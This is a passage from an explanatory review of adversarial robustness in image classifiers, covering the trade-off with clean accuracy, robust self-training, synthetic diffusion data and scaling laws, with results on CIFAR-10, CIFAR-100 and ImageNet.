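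The learner has to find it from examples. In the version Raghunathan and colleagues used in 2020, the learner fits a cubic spline, the curve that bends as little as possible while passing through the training points. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker can move them by 0.1.

Standard training needs a curve with outputs of 0, 1 and 2 at positions 0, 1 and 2. The curve that bends least is a straight line, which also gives the right answer at every other whole number. It is wrong only at the rare positions in between, such as 2.1, where it gives 2.1 instead of 2.

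Robust training also requires an output of 2 at 1.9 and 2.1, and does the same around 0 and 1. The curve must now flatten out at each training point and climb steeply between them. After 2.1 it has no more points to pass through, so it continues at its current, almost flat slope. At position 5 it gives about 2.1, an error of nearly 3.

All the altered points had correct labels, and the curve fitted every one. But the curve became less accurate further away, where there was no data. Standard training did well there because the simplest curve through the original training points happened to follow the overall trend, and the altered points ruled that curve out.

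More data fixes this, because once the training set includes every whole number, the robust curve has a correct step at each one. In the 2019 simulations, robust training had a higher clean error than standard training with small samples, but the difference shrank as the sample grew. Robust training eventually had the lower error because it also got the rare in-between positions right. The fitting problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution, and a failure of optimisation can't explain the higher error with small samples.

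The result depends on the robust solution being more complicated than the standard one. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct output constant, so that a flat line was both the simplest and the most robust answer, robust training helped at every sample size. They found the same on MNIST, where adversarial training reduced clean error most when there were few examples. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on larger MNIST samples. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how they initialised the network.

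The 2020 paper shows that an extra, correctly labelled example can increase error in linear regression too. Suppose the true weights of three features are 1, 0 and 0, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 0. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data will set all three to 0. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the learned weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

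Raghunathan and colleagues derive a general formula for when extra examples do harm. For instance, they do no harm if they and the original data together determine every weight. This is a reason to expect the trade-off to shrink with more data, at least in this kind of regression.

### Does the gap shrink on photographs?

To test this on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2 on training subsets of different sizes, once with standard training and once with adversarial training. The gap in clean accuracy between the two shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

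This supports the staircase explanation, but the 2019 experiment used attack limits of only 1/255 to 4/255, and the trend may not hold at the usual 8/255.

### Labelling more pictures automatically

Adding to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would normally require paying people to label more. In 2019, two groups independently found that a standard classifier could do the labelling instead, because it labels ordinary pictures well even though it is often wrong about altered ones.

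Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their version robust self-training. They train a standard classifier on the labelled pictures and use it to label a large set of extra ones. They then train a new classifier on both sets, using a robust method such as TRADES. In the staircase task, the straight line from standard training would label positions 3, 4 and 5 correctly, and robust training could then put a step at each one.

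Carmon and colleagues prove that this works in the task of Schmidt and colleagues. With enough unlabelled examples, the number of labelled examples that gives reasonable clean accuracy is also enough for high robust accuracy. Some of the automatic labels are wrong, but the errors mostly average out. Irrelevant inputs are a bigger problem. If only half of the extra inputs belong to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many extra inputs in total.

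For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Most of its pictures don't belong to any of the ten classes, so the team trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else, picked the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten classes, and left out any close to CIFAR-10 test pictures. With these 500,000 extra pictures, their network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Both accuracies rose, so the TRADES weight alone can't explain the gain.

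They also tested how much the labels matter. SVHN comes with 531,000 extra training pictures that have labels, so they could compare training with and without them:

| SVHN training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (limit 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled pictures | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with automatic labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

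Nearly all the benefit came from the pictures themselves, but the returns diminished. On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 extra pictures gave about half the robustness gain of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that differences in tuning make this trend hard to judge.

In the parallel study, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) hid most of CIFAR-10's labels. With 4,000 labelled pictures alone, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 pictures without their labels raised it to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% they got with all the labels. Giving half of the extra pictures random wrong labels lowered robust accuracy by less than ten points. Their explanation is that the extra pictures mainly teach the network to keep its answer the same when a picture changes slightly, which doesn't require the answer to be correct.

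Uesato and colleagues also took extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, but adding more did not always help. With 200,000 extra pictures, clean accuracy was 85.9% and robust accuracy, under a stronger attack, was 53.4%. With 500,000, clean accuracy fell to 78.3% and robust accuracy to 49.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to the larger set's many pictures from outside the ten classes. They had kept pictures whose search terms matched the classes and ranked them by a classifier's confidence, so the larger set included worse matches. They also found that their networks had low robust accuracy even on the training pictures, and that a much deeper network did better with the 200,000 extra pictures.

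Adding 500,000 pictures can help, as it did for Carmon and colleagues. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports that robust accuracy rose by 1.83 points when the number of extra pictures increased from 200,000 to 500,000. It adds the same caution that the extra pictures have to resemble CIFAR-10. Later work often generates suitable pictures instead of searching for them.

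Robust self-training also reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that it removes the loss completely in linear regression without noise, if there are unlimited unlabelled inputs. The resulting model is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the standard model, and attacks don't increase its error at all. On CIFAR-10, they combined the method with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the loss became smaller but did not disappear:

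| CIFAR-10 training method | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with automatic labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with automatic labels | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without extra pictures and by 4.6 points when both the standard and adversarial networks train on them. Comparing the adversarial network trained on extra pictures with the original standard network gives a drop of 3.4 points, but this understates the loss because standard training also benefits from the extra pictures.

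### When more data widens the gap

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove that the gap does not always shrink. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they use two classes with normally distributed features. In the simplest case, every feature has a mean of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. They train linear classifiers and limit the size of each weight. Their loss is the negative of the classifier's score for the correct label, so it falls as that score rises rather than counting mistakes.

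If the attack limit $\epsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, the gap in clean loss between the robust and the standard classifier grows with every added example. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$, the gap grows at first and later shrinks to zero. The growth continues at least as long as

$$n < \left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2 \max\left\{\frac32,\; 2\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon/\mu}\right\}$$

The logarithm has no upper limit as $\epsilon$ approaches $\mu$, so the gap can keep growing up to any sample size.

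The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Both learners multiply each training value by its label and take the average, which approaches $\mu$ as the training set grows. The standard learner gives the feature full positive weight if this average is above zero, but the robust learner does so only if it is above $\epsilon$, because otherwise the attacker could do more harm through the feature than the feature does good. The table shows the expected clean score for $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and a maximum weight of 1, calculated from the training objective. The best possible score is 1.

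| Training examples | Standard | Robust, $\epsilon = 0.9$ | Robust, $\epsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

With an attack limit of 0.9, the robust learner improves throughout, but the standard learner improves much faster at first. Because the true average is 1, a few examples are enough to show that it is above 0, but it takes many to show that it is above 0.9. The gap between the two learners therefore grows from 0.03 to 0.39 before it closes.

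With a limit of 1.5, the robust learner should ignore the feature, because the attacker can reverse it. With few examples, noise sometimes pushes the average above 1.5, and the learner uses the feature by mistake. That mistake helps on clean inputs, so the clean score falls to zero as more data corrects it.

### When the robust model itself gets worse

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the robust model is getting worse, as the column for 0.9 shows. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, therefore studied the robust model's own clean loss in the same setting. They describe three regimes, which depend on the strength of the attack:

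| Attack strength | Effect of more data on the robust model's clean loss, according to Min and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Well below $\mu$ | Always helps |
| Just below $\mu$ | Helps, then hurts, then helps again |
| $\mu$ or more | Hurts, after a possible short improvement |

The proof for the middle regime uses an incorrect formula for the best robust weight. The formula, taken from Chen and colleagues, reverses the sign of the weight when the average is smaller than $\epsilon$. Robust training maximises $wu - \epsilon|w|$, where $w$ is the weight and $u$ is the average. If $u$ is 0.3, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the weight can range from −1 to 1, the expression equals −0.2 for a weight of 1, −0.8 for a weight of −1 and 0 for a weight of 0. The best weight is therefore 0, but the formula gives −1.

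With the correct weight, more data always improves the robust model's clean loss in this setting when $\epsilon$ is below $\mu$, and the middle regime disappears. When $\epsilon$ is above $\mu$, more data still improves the clean loss at first and then worsens it. Chen and colleagues' theorem on the gap still holds, because the correction halves the gap at every sample size without changing when the gap grows or shrinks.

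Min and colleagues found separate evidence for a middle regime in simulations that counted classification errors instead of using the linear loss. With one feature and a class mean of 1, the clean error first rose and then fell as they added data, for attack limits between 0.7 and 1. In another simulation, which used support vector machines and again gave each feature a mean of 1, more data increased the clean loss at a limit of 0.7. More data may therefore hurt even when the attack is too weak to reverse a feature.

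Min and colleagues also prove that more data can hurt under strong attacks when the loss counts errors. In their example, one class lies in a row just above a horizontal line and the other in a row just below it, and the attacker can move a point by more than the distance between the rows. If an upper point is in the training set, robust training aims to give its label to every place the attacker could move it. This pushes the boundary below the lower row at that position, so the classifier mislabels the lower point there. At positions without training points, the boundary stays between the rows and the classifier makes no mistakes. The classifier therefore makes more mistakes as the training set covers more positions.

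In this example, as in the normal distributions with $\epsilon$ above $\mu$, the attack is strong enough to move one class to where the other usually lies. The condition under which the trade-off should disappear with unlimited data therefore doesn't hold and, as expected, more data doesn't remove the trade-off. The growing gap under weaker attacks is more relevant to photographs, because it occurs even though enough data eventually closes the gap.

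Chen and colleagues tested their predictions only on simulated data with simple models, not on deep networks, and so did Min and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 results above are closer to realistic scale, and they mostly show more data helping. At 8/255, the gap in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points with 500,000 extra pictures, while robust accuracy rose. The theory predicts this for a weak attack once the gap has passed its peak. These results don't show whether the gap grew at smaller sample sizes, though the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues suggest that it can. The clearest case here of more pictures hurting a deep network is the drop Uesato and colleagues saw at 500,000, which they attribute to unsuitable pictures, not to the strength of the attack.

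## Has scaling up the data improved both, and what gap remains?

Accuracy and robustness have both risen as training sets have grown from 50,000 pictures to tens of millions. Most of the added pictures are synthetic. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the added pictures, because researchers often also used larger networks and longer training.

### Millions of pictures from 50,000

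The usual generator is a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, write the noisy version of a picture $x_0$ as

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ increases. When $a_t$ is 0.25, for example, the picture has half its original strength and the noise has 87% of its full strength. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict the noise.

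To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture. If the network was also given the class of each picture during training, users can choose a class, such as frog or truck, so every synthetic picture comes with a label.

Gowal and colleagues trained robust classifiers on generated pictures in 2021. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer generator and up to 50 million pictures, and its recipe has become the usual starting point. Because the generator learned only from CIFAR-10's training pictures, everything in the synthetic pictures comes from those originals, the generator's design and random numbers. In some tasks, synthetic examples are therefore useless. In the task of Schmidt and colleagues, a generator fitted to a few examples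 would use the average of each class's examples as its centre. Averaging a million generated examples would give the same centre, so the classifier would not improve. Their lower bound on the number of examples needed also applies to a learner that starts by fitting a generator.

Synthetic data can still help a learner that makes poor use of its examples. Suppose someone measures the heights of 50 men and 50 women and predicts each new person's sex from the closest measured height. The prediction will switch back and forth wherever a tall woman or a short man is in the sample. If we instead fit a bell curve to each group, draw a million heights from the two curves and take a majority vote among the nearest thousand, the prediction switches only once between the two averages. This adds no new measurements, but it does add the assumption that each group's heights follow a bell curve, and any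 error in that assumption carries over to the generated heights.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 makes poor use of its examples. Huang and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which the training loss keeps falling while robust accuracy on test pictures gets worse. A network can memorise the right answers for slightly altered versions of 50,000 pictures, but doing this for millions is much harder. Synthetic pictures also give the network many variations of each class, though how plausible they are depends on how well the generator has learned the class.

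Huang and colleagues found that preserving 99% of a classifier's clean accuracy required keeping 14 directions in its internal features for a WideResNet-28-10 trained without synthetic data, and 11 for one trained with it. They relate this to an earlier finding that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that realism may not be the main reason synthetic data helps. If generated pictures are mostly easy, they add little coverage of the unclear and unusual pictures on which classifiers make many of their mistakes.

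### How much of the gain comes from the data?

Huang and colleagues list results for several amounts of synthetic data on CIFAR-10, some from their own runs and some from earlier papers. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, a different kind of network that divides a picture into small patches and compares them.

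| Network | Synthetic pictures | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 92.21% | 66.41% |
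| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

The first million images made the biggest difference. Clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by 8.1, even though the network was slightly smaller. Training was also twice as long, but training longer on the original images alone would have risked overfitting, so part of the value of extra data is that it makes long training worthwhile.

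The network trained on 20 million pictures was also trained for longer than the one trained on one million, but a rough calculation can separate the two effects. With one million pictures, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs added 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy. If each further doubling added as much, 2,400 epochs on one million pictures would give 91.9% clean accuracy and 64.9% robust accuracy. The network trained on 20 million pictures scored 0.5 and 2.4 points higher, respectively. The extra data probably contributed more than this, because the gains from longer training usually shrink, and training for too long can cause overfitting.

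The other rows are weaker evidence about the effect of data. The move to WideResNet-70-16 involved both 2.5 times as many images and a much deeper and wider network. The two ViT-B/2 runs use the same network, but the better one had 2.5 times as many images and four times as much training. These results show that both accuracies can rise together at larger scale, but not how much of the rise came from the additional images.

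### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training pictures. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100 includes the same networks trained with different amounts of synthetic data. The table adds one result from Huang and colleagues, who used the 2023 recipe with one million pictures.

| Network | Synthetic pictures | Recipe from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
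|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 2020 | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 2021 | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 2021 | 62.41% | 32.06% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 2023 | 68.34% | 35.72% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 2023 | 72.58% | 38.77% |

For the smaller network, changing the recipe while keeping one million pictures added 5.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 points of robust accuracy. Increasing the number of pictures to 50 million added another 4.2 and 3.1 points. So the newer generator and training method helped slightly more than using 50 times as many pictures. In the same table, with 50 million pictures and the 2023 recipe, the larger network scored 2.6 points higher on clean accuracy and 3.9 points higher on robust accuracy. Size could therefore account for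 much of the gain from WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10.

The clearest comparison is on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained two networks for 100 epochs, with and without four million synthetic pictures, and averaged three runs of each. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is usually measured at an attack limit of 4/255. For ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the synthetic pictures were associated with a rise in clean accuracy from 71.91% to 74.40% and in robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, clean accuracy rose from 73.75% to 74.67% and robust accuracy from 51.62% to 54.88%. Each comparison used the same network and number of epochs, so the synthetic pictures are the most likely cause. As on CIFAR-10, they improved robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

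Both networks started from DINOv3, a model that Meta had trained without labels on a very large image collection. When Huang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 from scratch instead, it reached 70.69% clean and 48.06% robust accuracy, both lower than with DINOv3. Training on a large set of ordinary images can therefore improve robustness even if those images are never attacked during training. But DINOv3 also learned from a different training task, so the gain is not due to the number of images alone.

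### Improving both without more pictures

Better training can also raise both accuracies on the same data. Huang and colleagues reuse the diffusion model itself, because the features it computes while removing noise contain useful information about what is in a picture. They train the classifier to produce similar features, using the loss

$$L_{\text{adv}} - 1.2\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\, d(x_t)\big)$$

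$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the ordinary adversarial training loss. $h(x')$ denotes the classifier's internal features for the attacked picture, and $d(x_t)$ denotes the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. A small extra network $g$ translates between the two kinds of features, and the cosine is highest when they point in the same direction. The diffusion model stays fixed during training and is not needed afterwards. The method made training about 4% slower on CIFAR-10 and 13% slower on ImageNet.

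| CIFAR-10 setting | Clean / robust accuracy without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, no synthetic pictures | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |

With one million images, alignment brought clean accuracy almost to the level of the unaligned network trained on 20 million, but robust accuracy remained more than three points lower. Alignment therefore seems to replace extra data better for clean accuracy than for robustness. On ImageNet, alignment raised the clean accuracy of both networks trained with synthetic images by about two points and their robust accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

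The choice of diffusion model matters too. Huang and colleagues also tried one million pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator trained on a much broader collection. These raised clean accuracy to only 91.59% and robust accuracy to 63.60%, both lower than with pictures from the model fitted to CIFAR-10. The broader training data didn't make Stable Diffusion more useful for this task, but it was also designed for much larger pictures.

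Diffusion features are not very robust by themselves. Yagoda and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of a fixed diffusion model, without adversarial training, and reported 81% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under AutoAttack for one of them. Their method adds random noise to every picture before classifying it, which can mislead an attack that relies on a single gradient. When Huang and colleagues accounted for this randomness by averaging over many noise samples, the 46% fell to 17.3%. One of the original classifiers was also more accurate under a ten-step attack (77.35%) than on clean pictures (77%), which suggests that the attack was not working properly.

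In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed how strongly adversarial training alters each picture. They identified training pictures that the network classified correctly but could misclassify under an attack at a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening the training attack on these pictures hardly affected the network's final robustness and could improve its clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that ambiguous pictures cause much of the loss of clean accuracy, although the two groups selected their pictures differently.

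Their method uses a weaker attack on the fragile pictures. It also blends two altered versions of a picture and trains the network to give the blend a correspondingly blended prediction. On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. For a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 50.96% to 51.76%, and clean accuracy rose only from 87.49% to 87.54%. These gains are small. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic pictures is 3.6 points better on clean accuracy and 11.6 points better on robust accuracy than the one trained with this method and no synthetic pictures, although the training recipes also differ.

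The main results in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) are more impressive, but they depend on information that a classifier wouldn't normally have. The network receives the attack limit $\epsilon$ as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. During training, $\epsilon$ varies between 0 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 of this kind has 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary adversarial training.

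No single setting gives both of those numbers. The clean accuracy comes from setting the network for no attack, and the robust accuracy from setting it for the strongest one. When it is set for no attack but attacked at 8/255, its accuracy is 11.68%. Fixed at 8/255, it has 87.44% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy, still 3.4 and 2.1 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training. These tests used a 20-step PGD attack, so the figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results. The gains also don't carry over to every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 of this kind had 21.82% robust accuracy at 8/255 even with the correct setting, compared with 39.61% for ordinary adversarial training.

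Another option is to combine a standard classifier with a robust one, as MixedNUTS does. On the RobustBench CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. The top model on that leaderboard, which has the same design as the robust half of the mixture and was also trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. Compared with that model, MixedNUTS has almost eight points more clean accuracy but slightly lower robust accuracy, by less than one point.

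### The remaining gap

The model that Bunzel names as the most robust on CIFAR-10 uses MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the internal features of an already trained robust network. Its 75.28% robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench now also reports 73.10% accuracy under an attack adapted to this model, which approximates the gradient of the operation that MeanSparse adds. This is slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. Bartoldson and colleagues trained that network, which now leads the leaderboard and has 93.68% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an adapted attack reduced the MeanSparse result from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the original network.

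The aligned ViT-B/2 of Huang and colleagues has 1.5 points more clean accuracy than the top model and 1.7 points less robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy of 72.03% would rank third on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which does not list it. The newest entries on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard are from 2024, so the rankings may miss other recent progress.

Bunzel measured the remaining gap in accuracy on clean pictures by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with standard ones. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points.

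| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Gap to the same or a similar design | Gap to exactly the same design | Gap between the ten most robust models and the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Robust models lose much more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even at the same attack limit. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many pictures of each. The averages for all models include work from as early as 2018, so they overstate the loss for current models. Robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 averaged 84.6% clean accuracy if published in 2020 and 93.2% if published in 2023.

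The comparisons between designs are also inexact. Of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, 94 had no published standard accuracy for their own design, so he used that of a related one. For WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, he used WideResNet-40-8's accuracy of 95.34%. He gives a higher figure, 96.0%, for WideResNet-28-10, and WideResNet-70-16 is deeper and wider than both, so the estimated gap is probably too small. The captions are also unreliable. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%.

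Even when a robust and a standard network share the same design, the accuracy gap between them depends on how well the standard one was trained. The standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points less than Bunzel's figure for the same design. For ImageNet, Bunzel used standard accuracies from an older training recipe although improved versions were available, and one robust model was 0.4 points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

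Subject to these cautions, synthetic data has narrowed the gap in standard accuracy between robust and standard versions of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. If the standard network's accuracy is 96.0%, the robust network that Wang and colleagues trained without extra pictures is 8.5 points behind, at 87.49%. The gap is 4.9 points with one million synthetic pictures and 3.6 with 20 million. If the standard network's accuracy is instead 94.78%, each gap is 1.2 points smaller. The comparison slightly favors the robust networks because the standard network had no extra pictures, which can help standard training too.

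The best standard models are even further ahead, with 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, but these scores don't show how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, yet the best score on each dataset stayed the same. The top ImageNet score, for example, belongs to CoCa, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures but was still labelled as using no extra data. Part of the 13-point gap on ImageNet therefore comes from comparing robust networks with standard ones trained on far more real pictures.

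## How far could more data of the same kind go?

The first million synthetic images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than the next 19 million did. To estimate where this trend leads, researchers fit scaling laws, equations that predict a network's performance from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. The most detailed scaling law for adversarial training, from Bartoldson and colleagues, implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data, and that getting close to that level would take far more computation than is feasible.

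### Varying size, quantity and quality

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images. Five of the seven quality levels came from one diffusion model, which they ran with between 5 and 20 denoising steps, since fewer steps leave more flaws. The other two came from two other generators, whose images were slightly better than the first model's at 20 steps.

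The measure of quality was FID, the Fréchet inception distance. A standard image network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the features of real pictures ($r$) with those of generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the features and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. Lower scores are better, and the seven levels ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. A score of 0 means only that these statistics match, so a generator that copied the real pictures would score 0 even though it would add nothing new.

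Almost every run used each picture only once. A run on 100 million pictures was therefore 20 times as long as a run on 5 million, so the law's estimate of what data contributes includes the benefit of longer training. Longer training without more pictures probably wouldn't bring the same improvement. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that accuracy levels off as training on a fixed dataset continues. The paper studies certified robustness, which requires a proof that no allowed change to a picture alters the label.

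### The equation

The law has one term for each thing that limits the network:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on the test set, which combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the part of the loss that a larger network would reduce, and $B'/D^{\beta}$ the part that more pictures would reduce. $E'$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become.

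Picture quality enters in two places:

$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

In the fit, the size term has a constant $A$ of 6.69 and an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.24, while the data term has a constant $B$ of 9.89 and an exponent $\beta$ of 0.23. The floor for perfect pictures, $E$, is 0.48. The quality exponents are −0.28 for $\zeta$ and 0.16 for $\epsilon$. Worse pictures raise the floor because $\epsilon$ is positive, and they also shrink $B'$ because $\zeta$ is negative, which leaves less to gain from adding more such pictures.

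For example, with the largest network (316 million parameters) and the best generator (FID 1.65), the size term is 0.061 and the floor is 0.561. Each tenfold increase in $D$ multiplies the data term by $10^{-0.23}$, or 0.59, so it removes 41% of the remaining loss caused by limited data. The accuracies in the table come from Bartoldson and colleagues' linear fit between loss and robust accuracy. They are accuracies against a 40-step attack, which are usually about one point higher than those against AutoAttack.

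| Training pictures | Data term | Total loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.185 | 0.807 | 65.3% |
| 100 million | 0.109 | 0.731 | 71.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.064 | 0.686 | 74.3% |
| 10 billion | 0.038 | 0.660 | 76.3% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.622 | 79.1% |

Going from 10 million to 100 million pictures lowers the loss by 0.076 and raises robust accuracy by nearly six points. The next tenfold increase adds about three points, and the one after that adds two. The figures above 100 million pictures are extrapolations.

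The effect of quality is easier to see with the size term set aside. This table compares an intermediate version of the diffusion model, the best generator and a hypothetical perfect one:

| FID | Fall in loss from 10 to 100 million pictures | Floor $E'$ | Robust accuracy at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 0.056 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 | 0.076 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.48 | 90% |

The plateau near 90% therefore belongs to perfect pictures. With the best generator in the study, the same law levels off at about 84%.

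### How well the law predicted new runs

The equation predicted the losses on two sets of pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it. It fitted poorly when they included the worst pictures. They also excluded small networks trained on large amounts of good data, which did worse than the equation predicts, although including these networks barely changed the equation's constants.

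A more practical test was to use the law to plan new networks. Adversarial training with this recipe takes about $7{,}822 \times N \times D$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger network means fewer pictures. According to the law, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the network and the dataset each about three times larger. With the worst pictures, the best split under a simpler fit was to make the network about five times larger and the dataset only twice as large.

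By this standard, the previous best CIFAR-10 network was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.11%.

Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, used about seven times that budget. It processed 500 million pictures, 300 million of them distinct, and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. For this network size and number of pictures, the law predicts 73.7% under the 40-step attack, or slightly less under AutoAttack. The network did about a point better than predicted, perhaps because its training data also included one real CIFAR-10 picture for every seven synthetic ones.

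Increasing the budget sevenfold raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points but clean accuracy by only 0.6. The forecasts for larger budgets are for robust accuracy, and no comparable law predicts whether clean accuracy would reach that of standard networks.

### The plateau and the cost of reaching it
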